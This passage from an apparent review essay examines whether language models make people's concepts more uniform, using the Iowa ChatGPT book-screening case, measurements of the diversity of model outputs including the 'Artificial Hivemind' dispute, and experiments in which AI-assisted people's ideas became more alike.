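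Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that monoculture can favour the outlook of particular groups, which connects their argument with an older one about injustice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses *hermeneutical injustice* for the disadvantage people suffer when their society lacks a concept for their experience because people like them had too little part in making its concepts. Her best-known example is women who were sexually harassed before the term existed and struggled to explain to others, or even to themselves, what was wrong. Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed extend the idea to generative AI. They argue that a model may lack the concepts a marginalised group uses to understand its own life, and that unequal access to knowledge through such systems can deepen the disadvantage.

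A new concept usually begins as a rare usage in a small group, and a model that favours frequent usage is likely to miss it or translate it into more familiar terms. People who expect this may stop offering their own accounts, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe as a form of self-silencing. Once a concept has entered its training text, however, a chatbot could help people name their experience. A woman describing her manager's behaviour in 1970 had no way to look up its name, whereas today a chatbot could supply the term in seconds. The injustice argument is therefore strongest for concepts that are still being formed.

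Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue for all nine risks using only reasoning and examples. They call their contribution "conceptual and diagnostic" and hope that others will measure the harms. Their examples make the mechanisms credible but don't show how often a model's answer closes off a debate.

### Sex acts and school libraries in Iowa

A recurring example is a school district in Mason City, Iowa. In May 2023, the state's governor signed a law that barred school libraries from holding books with descriptions or visual depictions of a "sex act". The district had no guidance from the state, and administrators thought they had too little time to read the books before term. According to *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023), the assistant superintendent asked ChatGPT whether each of almost 50 commonly banned books contained a description of a sex act. It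 answered yes for 19, and the district removed them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the district screened its entire catalogue, and Hagy (2023), in *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books explains why*, also describes a filter on the catalogue. But Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* supports the account of a short list. Administrators began with commonly challenged books and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sex, so people had narrowed the question considerably before ChatGPT answered it.

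Normative smuggling fits the case best. The assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, told Popular Science that the law's "age-appropriate" rule was "pretty subjective", while the test for sex acts was "more objective". But someone still had to decide how much detail a passage needs before it counts as a description, since a novel might mention a rape in half a sentence. Every yes or no from ChatGPT implied a threshold that nobody in the district had chosen or could see. When the magazine asked instead about "explicit or sexual scenes", the model put only four of the 19 books in that category. Asked twice about *The Kite Runner*, it gave contradictory answers.

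The term "sex act" was less open to interpretation than the example suggests. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported that the library rule relied on a definition in the state's criminal code. The Iowa Code's *Sex act* (2020) lists particular kinds of sexual contact between two or more people, and the Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 172* later widened parts of the list. The district's reported question to ChatGPT did not include the definition, so the model had to interpret a term that lawmakers had already defined. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the Bible as their borderline case, but Jensen (2026), in *Iowa Lawmakers Hate Reading Books Almost As Much As They Hate Queer Kids*, says the rule does not apply to the Bible or other religious texts.

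Buzz Bissinger, whose *Friday Night Lights* was among the 19 books, said it depicts no sexual acts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Iowa school district used ChatGPT to ban Buzz Bissinger's 'Friday Night Lights'* (2023) found that, when asked whether it does, ChatGPT had answered yes to the district and no to the paper's own reporter. If Bissinger is right, the answer the district received was a factual error about the book's contents rather than a case of ambiguity collapse.

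It is also debatable how much interpretive authority moved to ChatGPT. Under the district's procedure for challenged books, the superintendent convenes a committee within two weeks, and the committee makes a recommendation within five school days of meeting. Nobody used this procedure for the 19 titles. Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association told Pendharkar that the district should have followed it and consulted librarians. The superintendent replied that keeping a book with a sex act in it would risk breaking the law whatever a committee decided. The Intercept (2023) blamed Republican lawmakers and argued that ChatGPT was merely a tool for carrying out their policy. AP (2026) reported that an appeals court had let Iowa enforce the law while litigation continued, and had found that its restrictions on books were not "amorphous". On this evidence, ChatGPT replaced the people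 who would have judged particular books, but lawmakers and courts kept their power over the legal term.

The model's answers were not final either. A librarian looked over the list, the superintendent compared it with a parents' book-review website, and staff began reading the flagged books. Exman later wrote that she had picked out five to read before a final decision and was able to keep *Friday Night Lights* on the shelf. Reading only the flagged books, however, cannot reveal any that the model wrongly cleared.

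Other parts of the taxonomy would need evidence from more than one district. If many districts had asked the same question and received the same list, Iowa would have had a monoculture. If the lists had been as inconsistent as the answers about *Friday Night Lights*, children in neighbouring towns would have had different libraries under one law. A single episode also can't show whether administrators lost interpretive skill or patience with open questions, since either loss would take time.

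Exman defended the method in an essay quoted in *About that school district that banned books using ChatGPT*, arguing that it let the district identify the books that broke the letter of the law and keep the rest. Jensen says districts in general removed far more than the law required. If so, a quick and narrow reading might have protected more books than leaving each nervous teacher to decide what "sex act" could cover.

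### The comparison with dictionaries

Dictionaries, textbooks and rankings also settle meanings for many people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions collapse ambiguity all the time, but give three reasons to treat LLMs as a special case.

One argument concerns scale. A chatbot is always available and nearly free to use, so people bring many kinds of question to the same system, and any bias in how it interprets terms spreads widely. Nguyen's rankings also influenced law-school applicants across a country, but the range of questions a chatbot answers is new. A dictionary defines "landscaping" but leaves each reader to decide whether a trampoline counts, and readers decide differently. A chatbot supplies both the definition and its application. However, scale makes people more alike only if the answers agree, and in Iowa they often did not.

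They also suggest that people treat a chatbot's polished reply as *the* answer but are "perhaps more likely" to treat another person's reply as something to think about. The "perhaps" is needed because only evidence from users can settle this. Many people also treat a dictionary as the final authority, and they cannot ask it a follow-up question. But a dictionary entry usually lists several senses, while a one-sentence chatbot reply does not. Mason City's staff treated the chatbot's replies both as final and as something to think about. Exman told Popular Science that a yes from the chatbot meant a book's removal, but soon afterwards she was rereading books to check.

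Their remaining reason is that institutions settle meanings by recognisable procedures, with named authors and reasons that others can challenge. This is clearly true of courts and of the bodies that write medical guidelines. It is less true of dictionaries, whose readers have no right of appeal, though they can cite a particular edition, examine its evidence and quote a rival dictionary against it. A chatbot's answers are inconsistent, so its users have no fixed text to dispute. Mason City could have supplied what the model lacks by sending all 19 titles to its own committee. The objection is therefore strongest where people use a model's answer instead of a procedure, and weakest where the answer is one submission to it.

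Leaving a term open also causes problems. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves complain that AI researchers use words such as "bias" and "interpretability" in incompatible senses, which makes it hard to tell whether two studies concern the same thing. A settled definition would help. They also cite work on machine learning in criminal justice, where building a model forces policymakers to state an objective they had left vague. Stating it can break up a coalition that depended on the vagueness, but it can also show the public a trade-off that officials had hidden.

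### Uniform and fragmented meanings

The taxonomy lists two opposite harms, one in which everyone receives the same reading of a term and one in which different people receive different readings. Both can occur because they arise under different conditions. People are likely to receive the same reading when they put similar questions to the same few models and the answers vary little. They are likely to receive different readings when companies tune models to different audiences, when a chatbot adapts to each user, or when the answer depends heavily on wording and chance.

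Suppose 60% of people hold reading A of "equality" and 40% hold reading B. Two people drawn at random share a reading with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If everyone then adopts whichever reading a chatbot gives them, and it gives reading A nine times out of ten, that probability rises to 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and the share of people holding reading B falls to 10%. If the chatbot instead gives A to one half of the population and B to the other, according to their politics, the probability is 50%. A measure of overall diversity would show almost no change from the original 52%, even though everyone within each half now agrees and nobody meets the other reading.

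Since both outcomes count as harms, almost any result could seem to confirm the argument. Gur-Arieh and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss models that disagree about how to apply the same written rule. They take the disagreement as a sign that more than one reading is legitimate, and add that agreement might be worse because it would create a false consensus. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to say in advance which outcome they expect in a given setting. They would also need to know whether people were aware of readings other than their own before they used the model.

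## Measurements of how varied the models' own concepts are

A chatbot can make people's concepts more alike only if it gives different people similar answers. Several research groups have measured this similarity by putting the same question to models many times and comparing the replies. Because these studies don't involve users, they show how varied the concepts offered by models are, but not whether people adopt them.

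### Simulated people and real ones

Some social scientists have proposed using LLMs in place of human participants, which works only if a model can imitate the differences among people and not just their average. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested this on concepts by having ten open-source models simulate populations of individuals and comparing the results with earlier human data.

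In one task, people saw a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" and clicked on the colour they most associated with it, out of 88. Each person did this twice per word. Suppose half of all clicks for "obligation" are grey and half are red. There might be two groups of people with different associations, or everyone might waver between the same two colours. People's concepts would differ only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, researchers check whether a person's two answers are more similar to each other than to other people's answers.

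The other task was the similarity test of Marti and colleagues, which covers animals and politicians. Murthy and colleagues used the same kind of clustering model to group the simulated individuals and to estimate how likely each population was to hold more than one concept of, say, a finch.

In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), the researchers had to simulate separate people because a single model contains none. They raised the "temperature", a setting that makes the choice of each token more random, or wrote prompts describing different personas. Putting unrelated or shuffled text in the prompt added more variety than either method. The paper warns that added randomness often just makes the answers incoherent.

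No model matched human diversity on both tasks. In the colour task, people scored 15.82 on the study's measure of differences between individuals, and every model scored lower. In the similarity task, a few models without post-training alignment reached the human level, but for most models and words the clustering showed little sign of more than one concept. By contrast, Marti and colleagues had estimated that there are at least ten to thirty variants among people, even for common nouns.

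Murthy and colleagues found that alignment usually reduced diversity further. They compared models trained on human or AI preference ratings with versions trained to follow instructions but not yet aligned in this way. On the colour task, Google's Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature.

All ten models are now dated. A preprint of the study appeared in 2024, and developers have since released newer generations of families such as Gemma. The tasks, such as judging whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch, are also very different from what people usually ask chatbots. The study still gives the most direct evidence that a model can lack variety in how it sorts cases, and not only in how it writes.

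### Counting claims

People more often ask a chatbot for information about a topic. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, since revised), Wright, Masud and colleagues measured how varied the claims in such answers are. They tested 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025, from OpenAI and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They put each of 155 topics, including democracy, free speech and the Berlin Wall, into 200 templates such as "write me an essay about…", and collected 1.7 million responses.

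A Llama model then split the responses, three sentences at a time, into about 70 million claims. Another program put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall fell" would go in the same group, but "The Berlin Wall fell" would not, because it doesn't imply the year.

To turn the groups into a score, Wright and colleagues used a measure from ecology called Hill-Shannon diversity:

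D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group *i*. The result is an effective number of claims. Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the score falls to about 2.6, because most answers now repeat the same thing.

The score also depends on how thoroughly one samples. A thousand claims may exhaust a repetitive model but only scratch the surface of a varied one, which would then look less varied than it is. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's *coverage*, the share of a system's whole output that the groups found so far account for:

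V = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here *n* is the number of claims, f₁ the number of groups with a single claim and f₂ the number with two. If 200 of 1,000 claims occurred only once and 50 groups had two claims, coverage would be about 80%, so roughly one in five further claims would be new. Before comparing scores, the researchers cut the samples for each topic down to the lowest coverage that any system reached on it.

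Every system produced less varied claims than a web search. The top 40 Google results for a topic scored 3,110 on average, about 19% more than GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, at 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample often had lower coverage than the models' samples and the researchers could not correct for that. Models produced more varied claims when they could draw on search results than when they could not. Large models produced less varied claims than small ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

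Diversity also rose over time in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains between generations in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is evidence against the view that models are growing steadily narrower, and a reason not to assume that current models would do as badly as the ones Murthy and colleagues tested. However, a model may produce varied facts without having varied concepts.

Averages can hide whose knowledge is missing. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and the local-language articles significantly more for none. A person who asks in English about an event in one of those five countries is likely to get the account that English speakers give of it.

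The comparison with web search has limits. The score counts false and trivial claims as well as true and important ones, so a search result full of errors would raise it. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, and a single page may be no more varied than a single answer. The score is also only indirect evidence about concepts, because two essays on democracy could share hardly any facts and both treat democracy as a matter of holding elections.

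### What post-training promotes and drops

A model's diversity score might fall because the model has stopped producing nonsense or because it has stopped mentioning a serious option. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tried to find out which topics disappear, using climate change as their main example. They compared *base models*, which have had only the first stage of training on text, with the versions that developers release after further training.

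The researchers tested eight open model families on 64 versions of one request, such as "In a sentence, describe the best concrete approach to climate adaptation". They left "best" undefined to see whether the models would interpret it the same way. Each model answered each version 50 times. GPT-5 mini extracted keywords from the answers, and the researchers sorted a sample of these by hand before a program classified the rest. This produced 48 topics, and a manual check found 89% of the classifications correct.

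To isolate the effect of post-training, they fitted a statistical model to each topic. In simplified form, it is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + βX + γ + δ

where *p* is the probability that an answer mentions the topic, and *X* is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model. The terms γ and δ allow for the habits of each model family and the effect of each wording. A positive β means that post-training makes the topic more common.

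Renewable energy was the topic that gained most. For large post-trained models compared with small base ones, β was 3.8, which Peter and colleagues describe as making the topic about 45 times more likely to appear. But 45 is an odds ratio. If a small base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers (odds of 1 to 9), multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the probability to about 83%, about an eightfold increase.

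Post-training made social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy less common. Smaller, cheaper versions of leading commercial models, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku, mostly followed the same pattern but mentioned nuclear power much more often. On poverty and homelessness, post-training made reskilling and universal basic income more common, and reforms of landlordship and pensions less common.

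Peter and colleagues see a bias towards technical solutions in the climate results, but the wording of the request may explain part of it. Asking for one "concrete" approach in a sentence favours answers like solar panels over a transformation of society, and post-training teaches models to follow such instructions. The second topic also complicates the interpretation, because universal basic income is not a minor technical adjustment.

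The study nevertheless comes close to what Gur-Arieh and colleagues mean by ambiguity collapse. "Best" could mean cheapest, fastest, fairest or most likely to win votes, and a user who reads only answers about energy technology may not notice that the model has chosen one of these meanings. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that dropping some content is desirable, because base models also produce toxic and irrelevant text, but they don't claim to have settled which topics should be kept.

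### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models repeat themselves and one another so much that long exposure to them could make human thought more uniform. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where the lead author is a doctoral student.

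Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified 23.6% of them as requests to explain a concept. The researchers then put 100 of the questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and measured the embedding similarity of the answers.

In 79% of the combinations of model and question reported in the main paper, the model's answers to the question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page word for word, though models from the same developer are the most likely to give identical answers. Answers to more open-ended questions were only slightly more varied. Average similarity was 0.800 for questions that at least one human rater thought had more than 20 reasonable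 answers, and 0.837 for the others.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues took 50 answers from each of 25 models, reduced the answers' embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them. They reported "just two primary clusters", a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and reanalysed 2,150 answers from 43 older models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They found that a two-dimensional map is a poor guide to embeddings. In their data, the map's two dimensions captured only 25 to 41% of the variation in the answers, and capturing 90% took at least 60.

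They then looked for clusters in the full embeddings. Across twelve topics, one method found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17, and a third 4 to 23. On the original answers about time, the same methods found 42, 5 and 4. All three methods indicate that "two" is wrong, but their results differ too much for any of these figures to serve as a count of ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each of their 750 new answers about time and record what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The next most common comparisons were to a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). The figures exceed 100% in total because some answers offered several metaphors.

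The formula that Wright and colleagues used for claims gives an effective number of 6.2 metaphors here, but 132 of the answers listed several options. Among the 617 that gave one metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1% and the effective number drops to 1.9. In the older models' answers, the river accounts for 90.2% and weaving for 3.3%.

The corrected finding is one dominant metaphor with many rare ones around it, rather than two clusters, so it offers little comfort to anyone worried about sameness. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but they think the correction matters because rare alternatives that already occur are easier to bring out than alternatives a model never produces. They also found that time was among the least varied of their twelve topics, which included love, travel and the internet, so results for time alone make models in general look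 narrower than they are.

### How similar answers would be anyway

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a *null*, the similarity one would expect if models were not unusually alike. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to different questions, for example one introducing an invented religion and one describing what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. The median similarity of such pairs is about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the *same* question would score far higher, whoever wrote them, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

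Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, the similarity between pairs of answers that respond to the same question with different ideas. One answer may compare time to a river, for instance, and the other to a thief. To find such pairs for 15 questions, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer. For 50 questions, a program clustered the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers kept only pairs from different clusters. The median similarity was 0.70 with the labels and 0.72 with the clusters.

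| Pairs of answers to the same question | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |

Between 20 and 32% of pairs that express different ideas pass the threshold of 0.8, so a score above it cannot show that two answers contain the same idea. This happens because embedding similarity mixes an answer's ideas with the content that any answer to that question would have to include.

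An effect remains after this correction, since the pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured pass the threshold about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The comparison is inexact because Jiang and colleagues paired answers from the same model, using a setting meant to increase variety, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues drew on a pool of answers from 43 models. Some of the gap may therefore reflect single models repeating themselves, which would not show that different models agree.

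The stricter null could also hide some real sameness. It uses only answers written by models, so if all models share a style when they write about time, that style also makes the river and thief answers more similar to each other. And when Claude Fable 5 is used to sort answers by the ideas they express, its own concepts help set the standard the researchers use to judge other models.

A human baseline would resolve much of this, but neither study has one. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people asked to write a metaphor about time might well usually choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through an online platform, but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that LLMs had written most of them.

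Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models can be told apart by their answers. For each question, they took the 50 most similar answers out of all 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had contributed. If every model had its own distinctive way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. They found about eight models on average and treated this as a sign of convergence. But if the models were completely interchangeable, the 50 answers would be like a random draw and come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to the result for distinct models than to the result for interchangeable ones, and nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 authors who think independently.

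Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish that an Artificial Hivemind exists, but they leave the question open. They also reject the claim that only changes to training can restore variety, because changing the prompt raised measured diversity in their tests.

Their criticism does not apply to another part of the original study, which suggests why alignment might narrow a model's answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the ratings with scores from *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training. The scores matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good, or disagreed about them. If a reward model gives a higher score to one of several answers that people like equally, training will make the chatbot give that answer more often. This mechanism is plausible,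 but Jiang and colleagues did not train any models to test it, and they say their study doesn't establish the cause.

### Models that apply the same definition differently

Models that favour the same metaphor may still disagree about which cases a word covers. A request for a metaphor has no right answer and a few famous examples to draw on, but a user who asks whether a news article is biased wants a judgement about that article. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) studied how such judgements change with the definition of bias in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*.

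The researchers chose four kinds of media bias (linguistic, gender, political and context) and defined three different concepts of each. Linguistic bias, for example, could mean loaded choice of words, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels. They wrote a short and a long definition of each concept, making 24 in all. They randomly assigned definitions to 354 people in the United States, each of whom rated six news articles from 1 to 6 for all four kinds of bias. Four language models rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions.

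People's ratings depended on the concept. The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 when the definition was about word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar and 2.97 when it was about labels. Longer explanations of the same concept made little difference. The largest difference between concepts was about 0.8 points for linguistic bias but only 0.19 for political bias.

The models' ratings shifted more than people's did. In nearly every comparison, the largest difference between concepts was about 1.3 to 4 times as large for a model as for people. For example, GPT-4o's average rating for political bias moved by 0.76 points. The gap is even larger in the study's measure of how much of the variation in ratings the definition explains. That measure exaggerates the gap because people given the same definition also disagree with one another, which reduces the share the definition explains.

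One possible explanation is that people combine a definition with their existing idea of bias, while models stick more closely to the text they are given. The participants' behaviour fits this account. They could reopen a definition while rating, and they did so in about 21% of cases for linguistic and context bias but in only 6.5% for gender and political bias, where they probably had firmer ideas of their own. However, the study has no correct ratings for comparison, so a model's stronger reaction to a definition doesn't show that it applied the definition properly.

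Changing the concept of gender bias also affected some models more than others. It moved GPT-4o's average rating by 0.96 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.80, but moved the average for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by only 0.06. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take disagreement between models over one written rule as a sign that the rule has several legitimate readings. Here, Llama may instead have failed to distinguish between the definitions, though a Qwen model of about the same size did distinguish them.

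A written definition strongly influences a model's classifications, so a researcher who supplies her own codebook keeps some control over the concept. The choice of model still matters, as the Llama result shows. Wessel and colleagues always supplied a definition, so they did not measure what concept of bias models apply without one. Most chatbot users who ask whether an article is biased don't supply a definition.

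### From the supply of concepts to their users

Measurements like these can show which readings of a word a model offers, how often it offers each one, and whether switching to another model would help, but not whether anyone adopts the readings. A hypothetical calculation illustrates how much adoption matters.

Suppose a share *u* of the population takes its concept of a word from a chatbot, and everyone else keeps the concept they had. Let *h* be the probability that two people share a concept without the chatbot, *m* the probability that two of the chatbot's answers express the same one, and *c* the probability that an answer matches the concept of a randomly chosen person. The probability that two people share a concept is then

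(1 − u)²h + 2u(1 − u)c + u²m

If *h* is 0.30, *c* is 0.35 and 10% of people adopt the chatbot's answer, the probability is between 31 and 32%, whether the chatbot is very repetitive (*m* = 0.9) or fairly varied (*m* = 0.5). If half adopt it, the probability is 47.5% with the repetitive chatbot and 37.5% with the varied one. The variety of a model's answers therefore makes a large difference only when many people adopt them.

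The studies in this section mainly estimate quantities like *m*. Murthy and colleagues also had human data comparable with *h*, but no study here measured *u*. The value of *u* may differ from word to word, since people probably accept a chatbot's account of an unfamiliar technical term more readily than its account of fairness. The value of *m* may also be different in practice, because the researchers mostly sent single questions with no information about the person asking, whereas real users add details, object and ask again, and some chatbots adapt to what they know about a user.

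The missing human baseline would also help to estimate *c*. A chatbot that nearly always compares time to a river displaces few other comparisons if most people would choose that one anyway. Otherwise it could displace many, but only among people who adopt its answer.

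## Experiments on whether assisted people's ideas grow more alike

Researchers test whether people adopt a chatbot's suggestions by randomly assigning participants to do a creative task with or without AI and comparing the results. The unassisted group provides the human baseline that the studies of the "Artificial Hivemind" lacked. Most of these experiments concern stories and product ideas, so they provide only indirect evidence about concepts and definitions.

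### How a set can narrow while every idea improves

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, point out that quality and novelty are properties of a single idea, while diversity is a property of a set. An invented example shows how ratings of single ideas and the diversity of the set can move in opposite directions. Four people each suggest an improvement to a public library, first alone and then with a chatbot, and a judge scores every suggestion out of 10.

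| Person | Idea alone | Score | Idea with a chatbot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A café | 5 | A café with local art | 7 |
| B | Later opening hours | 6 | Later opening hours for students | 7 |
| C | A children's theatre | 4 | A café with author talks | 6 |
| D | A repair workshop | 5 | A café with board games | 7 |

Everyone does better with the chatbot, and the average score rises from 5 to 6.75. When people worked alone, no two had the same kind of idea. With the chatbot, three of the six possible pairs of people both suggest a café, and nobody suggests the theatre or the workshop any more. A library that can afford one improvement is better off, since the best score rises from 6 to 7, but one that wants four different improvements is worse off.

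Terwiesch and colleagues study product development, where success depends on the best idea and diversity matters only as a way to find it. Concepts are different, because a society does not pick one account of privacy and discard the others.

The usual measure of a set's diversity is embedding similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers. This average can miss some kinds of narrowing. If half the answers are nearly identical versions of one idea and the other half are nearly identical versions of a very different idea, the average is moderate despite the repetition. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore also used a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network of links that connects all the answers. In the two-idea case, almost every link is very short, which reveals the repetition.

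### Stories, gifts and essays

The finding that assisted people's ideas grow more alike became well known through an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which 293 people wrote stories, some after seeing ideas from GPT-4. Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) report in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* that the ideas improved the stories of less creative writers but did little for more creative ones. As a set, the stories written with AI ideas were less diverse. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found similar narrowing among people who used ChatGPT to come up with ideas.

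Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reached the same conclusion about brainstorming by reanalysing data from Lee and Chung (2024). Lee and Chung's participants worked on everyday problems, such as choosing a present, and those who used ChatGPT had more creative ideas than those who searched the web or worked alone. The reanalysis found that the ChatGPT users' ideas were also less diverse. Terwiesch and colleagues, including Meincke and Nave, caution that Lee and Chung designed the tasks to measure individual creativity, not the diversity of a group's ideas.

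Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked whether AI also reduces differences between cultures. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in only one country. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and also wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. For a randomly chosen group in each country, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words to continue the sentence whenever the writer paused.

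The writers accepted about 12% of the suggestions they saw, but the accepted text made up about half of the average assisted Indian essay and 42% of the average assisted American one. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays from the same country also became more alike, but to a lesser extent.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the assisted essays from each country with the unassisted essays from the other to see which group had moved more towards the other. AI increased the similarity of Indian essays to unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and of American essays to unassisted Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small. The significance tests also treat every pair of essays as a separate observation. The main comparison between countries covers 6,960 pairs, but only 118 people wrote the essays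 and each essay appears in many pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the very low p-values suggest.

In a second test, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict a writer's country from the embedding of an essay. It was right 90.6% of the time for unassisted essays and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 36 of the 65 assisted writers were Indian, always guessing "India" would have been right about 55% of the time, so the assisted emails retained almost nothing the model could use to tell the two countries apart.

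Some of the changes affected content. An unassisted essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an assisted one spoke of family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", though it also mentioned oil lamps and fireworks. Three of the 36 assisted Indian writers chose sushi as their favourite food, and none of the unassisted ones did. The tool's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi. The share who chose Christmas as their favourite festival was almost the same, at 12.5% without assistance and 13.9% with it. Agarwal and colleagues consider these numbers too small for firm conclusions about people's preferences.

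The experiment shows that giving two populations the same autocomplete tool can make their writing more alike. Part of the increase in similarity is almost automatic, since GPT-4o supplied roughly half the words. The experiment did not test whether the writers would have described Diwali any differently the next day with the tool switched off.

### Differences in content and in wording

If two people expressed different ideas in the same polished style, the similarity score would rise without any loss of ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this with 200 ideas from students on a design course and 200 from GPT-4, all for new products for college students priced under $50. The average similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas, 0.41 among GPT-4's ideas when it received no examples, and 0.43 when it received examples.

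The researchers then had a language model rewrite all 400 ideas and measured them again. Between 80 and 90% of the gap remained, so most of it came from the content of the ideas rather than their wording. GPT-4's ideas were also seven times as likely as the students' to rank among the top 10% by potential customers' willingness to buy. By this measure, people have a good reason to use GPT-4 even though its ideas are more repetitive.

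This is the largest recent study of the question, but it compares people with a model rather than assisted people with unassisted ones. It indicates what would happen if everyone submitted a chatbot's ideas unchanged. A student who rejects nine of ten suggestions and reworks the last may end up with something quite different.

GPT-4 is also an old model now. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) notes that earlier work on sameness tested particular models at one moment, and that it is unclear whether the problem is temporary. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models gave more diverse ideas than older ones, though still less diverse than the students'. Pooling ideas from different companies' models increased diversity further, so a population's ideas may narrow less if its members use several models rather than the same one.

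### What the pooled evidence shows

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants in a meta-analysis. To compare experiments that used different scales, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*:

g = J · (M₁ − M₀)/s

Here M₁ and M₀ are the average scores with and without AI, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the overestimation of effects in small studies. An effect size of −1 means the assisted group scored one standard deviation lower on average.

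People who worked with AI produced more creative ideas than people who worked alone (*g* = 0.27), but less diverse ones (*g* = −0.86). If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the typical assisted score for creativity is higher than about 61% of unassisted scores. For diversity, it is lower than about 81% of them.

However, the diversity estimate of −0.86 combines only six effects from four studies with 1,017 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.33 to −0.40. Removing one outlier shrinks the estimate to −0.66. The effects also vary far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular task.

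The diversity estimate also depends on which studies were included. One of the four, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, appears from its title and list of 60 models to compare stories by people with stories by machines. If so, it belongs with the comparisons between humans and AI and provides little evidence about assisted people. Holzner and colleagues also left the best-known contrary experiment, by Ashkinaze and colleagues, out of the estimate, although they used it elsewhere in the analysis. The direction of the result is probably right for tasks like story writing, but its size is uncertain.

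### After the chatbot is withdrawn

The long-term effects of AI tools on conceptual diversity depend on how people think without them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, studied this with 61 students in China. On each of seven days, the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and solved a product design problem. On days 2 to 6, 31 of them could use ChatGPT while the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and again a month later.

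ChatGPT users produced better ideas while they had access to it, but their ideas were also more alike. Most of the advantage in quality disappeared when they lost access. A month later, though, the former users' ideas for the sponge were still more similar to one another than the other group's were, with an average similarity of 0.39 against 0.33. The groups had been almost equal on the first day, at 0.35 and 0.36.

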